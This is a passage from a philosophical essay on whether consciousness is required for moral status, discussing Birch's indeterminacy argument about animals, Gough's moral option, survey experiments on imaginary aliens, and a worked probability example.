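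The principle contradicts moral quasi-consciousness, at least for beings that behave alike. But Birch argues that type-B materialists, who accept the explanatory gap, can't apply the principle to most animals.

The obstacle is the same indeterminacy that Kammerer uses to deny that consciousness has a special moral role. "Conscious" might refer to a high-level functional property, F, such as having information in a global workspace, or to the neural mechanism, N, that produces F in human brains. Birch accepts that consciousness has a special moral role and asks what the indeterminacy implies for animals.

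N probably involves the neocortex, which evolved after the ancestors of mammals separated from those of other living animals. Birds, fish, octopuses and insects might therefore have F without N, and so might future robots. They are conscious if "conscious" refers to F, but not if it refers to N. If nothing settles which it refers to, there is no fact about whether they are conscious, and so no fact about whether their interests deserve higher priority.

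Birch's argument makes almost every animal that isn't a mammal a doubtful case, whereas ordinary vagueness, like that of baldness, would leave only a few borderline species. One of his examples is an experiment by Robyn Crook on pygmy octopuses. After an injection of acid, the octopuses groomed the injured spot, and they stopped when Crook gave them a local anaesthetic. They also came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid the one where they had received the acid. Researchers generally treat such behaviour as evidence of pain. If Birch is right, they could learn everything about the octopus and still find no answer to whether it felt pain.

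#### Can successful predictions settle the reference?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested a way to choose between F and N. Suppose a woman often calls places "that sort of neighbourhood", and all the neighbourhoods she has in mind are prosperous and have few guns. If she uses the phrase to predict that someone will soon pick up the litter, and her predictions come true because the neighbourhoods are prosperous, the phrase probably refers to prosperity.

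We also use the concept of consciousness to make predictions. For example, someone who consciously sees a face is more likely to remember it later. Birch doubts that this helps, because F and N both explain the memory, F in terms of how the mind works and N in terms of how neurons carry out that work. This resembles Lee's point about levels of explanation.

#### The reflective bird

Even if there is no fact about whether an octopus is conscious, we still have to decide how to treat it. Birch considers several rules for such cases. One lets each person decide whether to treat these animals as conscious, provided she is consistent. But then an arbitrary choice determines how she should treat most of the animal kingdom. Another requires us to treat all these animals as conscious. Birch objects that if we could save only one of two animals from torture, and only one was definitely conscious,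 this rule would forbid us to take that difference into account.

The remaining rules protect the doubtful cases but give extra weight, or absolute priority, to animals that are definitely conscious. If a species of bird evolved the ability to think about ethics, it could use the same rules to rank mammals below birds, and we would have little basis for objecting. The birds would form their own concept of experience by reflecting on their own minds, and it would be indeterminate whether that concept referred to F or to the mechanism in their brains that produces F.

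Birch concludes that type-B materialists face an unpleasant choice, though he adds that this doesn't make their view false. A pluralist about moral significance would avoid the choice by giving up the higher priority principle, an option Birch mentions but finds unattractive. If F matters equally whether a bird's brain or a mammal's produces it, we don't need to know which property "conscious" refers to, and the birds and the humans should give each other's interests the same weight. This is an advantage of pluralism, because neither side could give the other an impartial reason why its own interests should come first. But the advantage is limited to the problem Birch describes, and someone who accepts the principle on other grounds may prefer to live with that problem.

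### Gough on moral status and consciousness

Lee, Birch and most others in the debate assume that we first find out whether a being is conscious and then ask how much that matters. In *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, Gough (2024) proposes that moral status is part of what determines whether a being is conscious. He calls this view the *moral option*.

His main evidence is the scientific debate about whether fish feel pain. Researchers on both sides largely agree about what fish do after an injury, and that the fish enter a state that helps them avoid further damage, competes with their other motives and responds to painkillers. They disagree about how similar this state has to be to human pain to count as pain. No fish has a state that is similar in every way, so the researchers need some basis for choosing which similarities count.

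Some researchers say they choose features that reflect the function of pain, which is to avoid damage. Gough points out that they also ask whether an injured fish will accept a disadvantage to get a painkiller. A painkiller doesn't help the fish avoid damage, and may do the opposite. He thinks they ask because they want to know whether the state is bad for the fish, beyond the injury itself, and so are looking for similarities that would matter morally.

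A simpler explanation is that people in pain will give something up for relief, so a fish that does the same has something in common with creatures we know can feel pain. A researcher could use this as evidence without having any view about what we owe to fish. Gough is right that the choice of criteria needs a rationale, but his examples don't show that the rationale has to be moral.

Gough uses teapots to explain two versions of the moral option. Facts about how people make and drink tea determine the criteria for being a teapot, but whether a particular object meets them depends on its size, shape and resistance to heat. Similarly, moral facts might determine the criteria for consciousness, while entirely non-moral facts determine whether a fish meets them. In the other version, the fish's own moral status is part of what makes it conscious.

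Gough thinks that something can have moral status without being conscious. He believes that people in comas have moral status, and that a rainforest might too. On the version he prefers, a being is conscious only if it is appropriate to empathize with it by imagining its point of view and caring about what we find there. A rainforest doesn't meet this condition because it has no point of view to imagine.

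But the warehouse robot seems to have one, and it also has the right kinds of states, at least by the folk profile. If it had full moral standing too, Gough would find it hard to deny that it was conscious. His view therefore leaves little room for a being that is morally quasi-conscious but feels nothing. The common-sense claim that quasi-conscious beings are conscious might be true, but partly because of those beings' moral standing.

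If Gough is right, the doctor treating the burned alien can't first settle whether it is conscious and then use the answer to decide how much its burn matters, because she would need some idea of its moral standing to settle whether it is conscious. He also offers an explanation of why zombies seem to matter so little. When a philosopher stipulates that a creature has no experience, we take this as an instruction not to put ourselves in its place. Our judgement that the creature doesn't matter may then reflect the instruction rather than anything we have discovered about the creature. Sentientists can answer that we are right not to put ourselves in the zombie's place, since it has no experience for us to imagine.

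### What people think about imaginary aliens

Philosophers often appeal to what most people think about consciousness and moral standing. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues investigated these views in three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults (*Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*).

The participants read about pairs of nearly identical alien species. In one pair, for example, both species could see, but only one could distinguish very similar shades of red. They then learned that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that scientists could save only one group. The participants chose which group to save and rated how conscious each species was. The researchers did not define "conscious" for them.

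One group always contained ten aliens with the feature under study. If a participant saved that group, the next participant saw one more alien in the group without the feature, and if she saved the other group, the next participant saw one fewer. Over a long chain of participants, the size of the second group settled around the point at which people valued the two groups equally.

The first experiment had 50 participants and compared species that differed in two related ways. The second had 212 participants and tested one feature at a time. The table gives its results.

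| Feature | Number without the feature that people valued as much as ten with it |
|---|---|
| Distinguishes similar shades | 16.2 |
| Links a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has DNA made of the same building blocks as ours | 12.2 |
| Has eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
| Has red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
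| Hides when caught stealing | 9.7 |

The third experiment, with 390 participants, gave similar results. The features that made a species seem more conscious generally also made people want to save it. The mirror and the hiding made the aliens seem considerably more conscious, but had less effect on whom people saved than their ratings would predict. Participants apparently cared more about whether an alien could see well than about whether it was aware of itself. Without the mirror and the hiding, the correlation in both of the larger experiments was 0.99, although this covers only six features.

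This fits Lee's description of common sense as connecting moral standing with consciousness. But it doesn't show that people would deny equal standing to a quasi-conscious being. Participants rated nearly all the aliens as quite conscious, with averages above 70 out of 100, and nobody had to compare a conscious alien with an unconscious one whose states worked the same way. An alien that distinguishes more colours also has different abilities, so people may have been responding partly to those.

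Mazor and colleagues ran a further experiment to test whether beliefs about consciousness explain the preference for red-blooded aliens. Participants chose whether to save 11 green-blooded aliens, 10 red-blooded ones or 10 yellow-blooded ones. Half of the 502 participants included in the analysis read that all three species were equally conscious, and the other half read that their blood was equally warm. Most people saved the largest group. But among those who read that the species were equally conscious, 29 of the 33 who chose a smaller group saved the red-blooded aliens.

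The colour of an alien's blood seems irrelevant to whether it deserves to live, so these participants were probably favouring the aliens that seemed more like humans. That is a good reason not to treat such choices as a guide to what is right, and Mazor and colleagues don't. Even if every participant had based every choice on consciousness alone, we would have learned only what people value, and they could all be wrong about the warehouse robot.

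### An illustration with invented numbers

Someone unsure about all this may still have to decide how to treat the alien. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate how uncertainty about whether the alien is conscious combines with uncertainty about whether consciousness is required.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the alien is conscious, and take for granted that if it is, its burn matters as much as a human's. Suppose also that if it isn't conscious, there is a 30% chance that its burn matters equally anyway. The chance that the burn matters equally is then:

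0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44

The chance that the alien has a state that matters as much as pain is 44%, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that it has such a state but feels nothing. Someone certain that no unfelt state could matter as much as pain would put the chance at only 20%. If the doctor then learned that the alien was not conscious, that person's estimate would drop to zero, while the estimate in our example would drop only to 30%.
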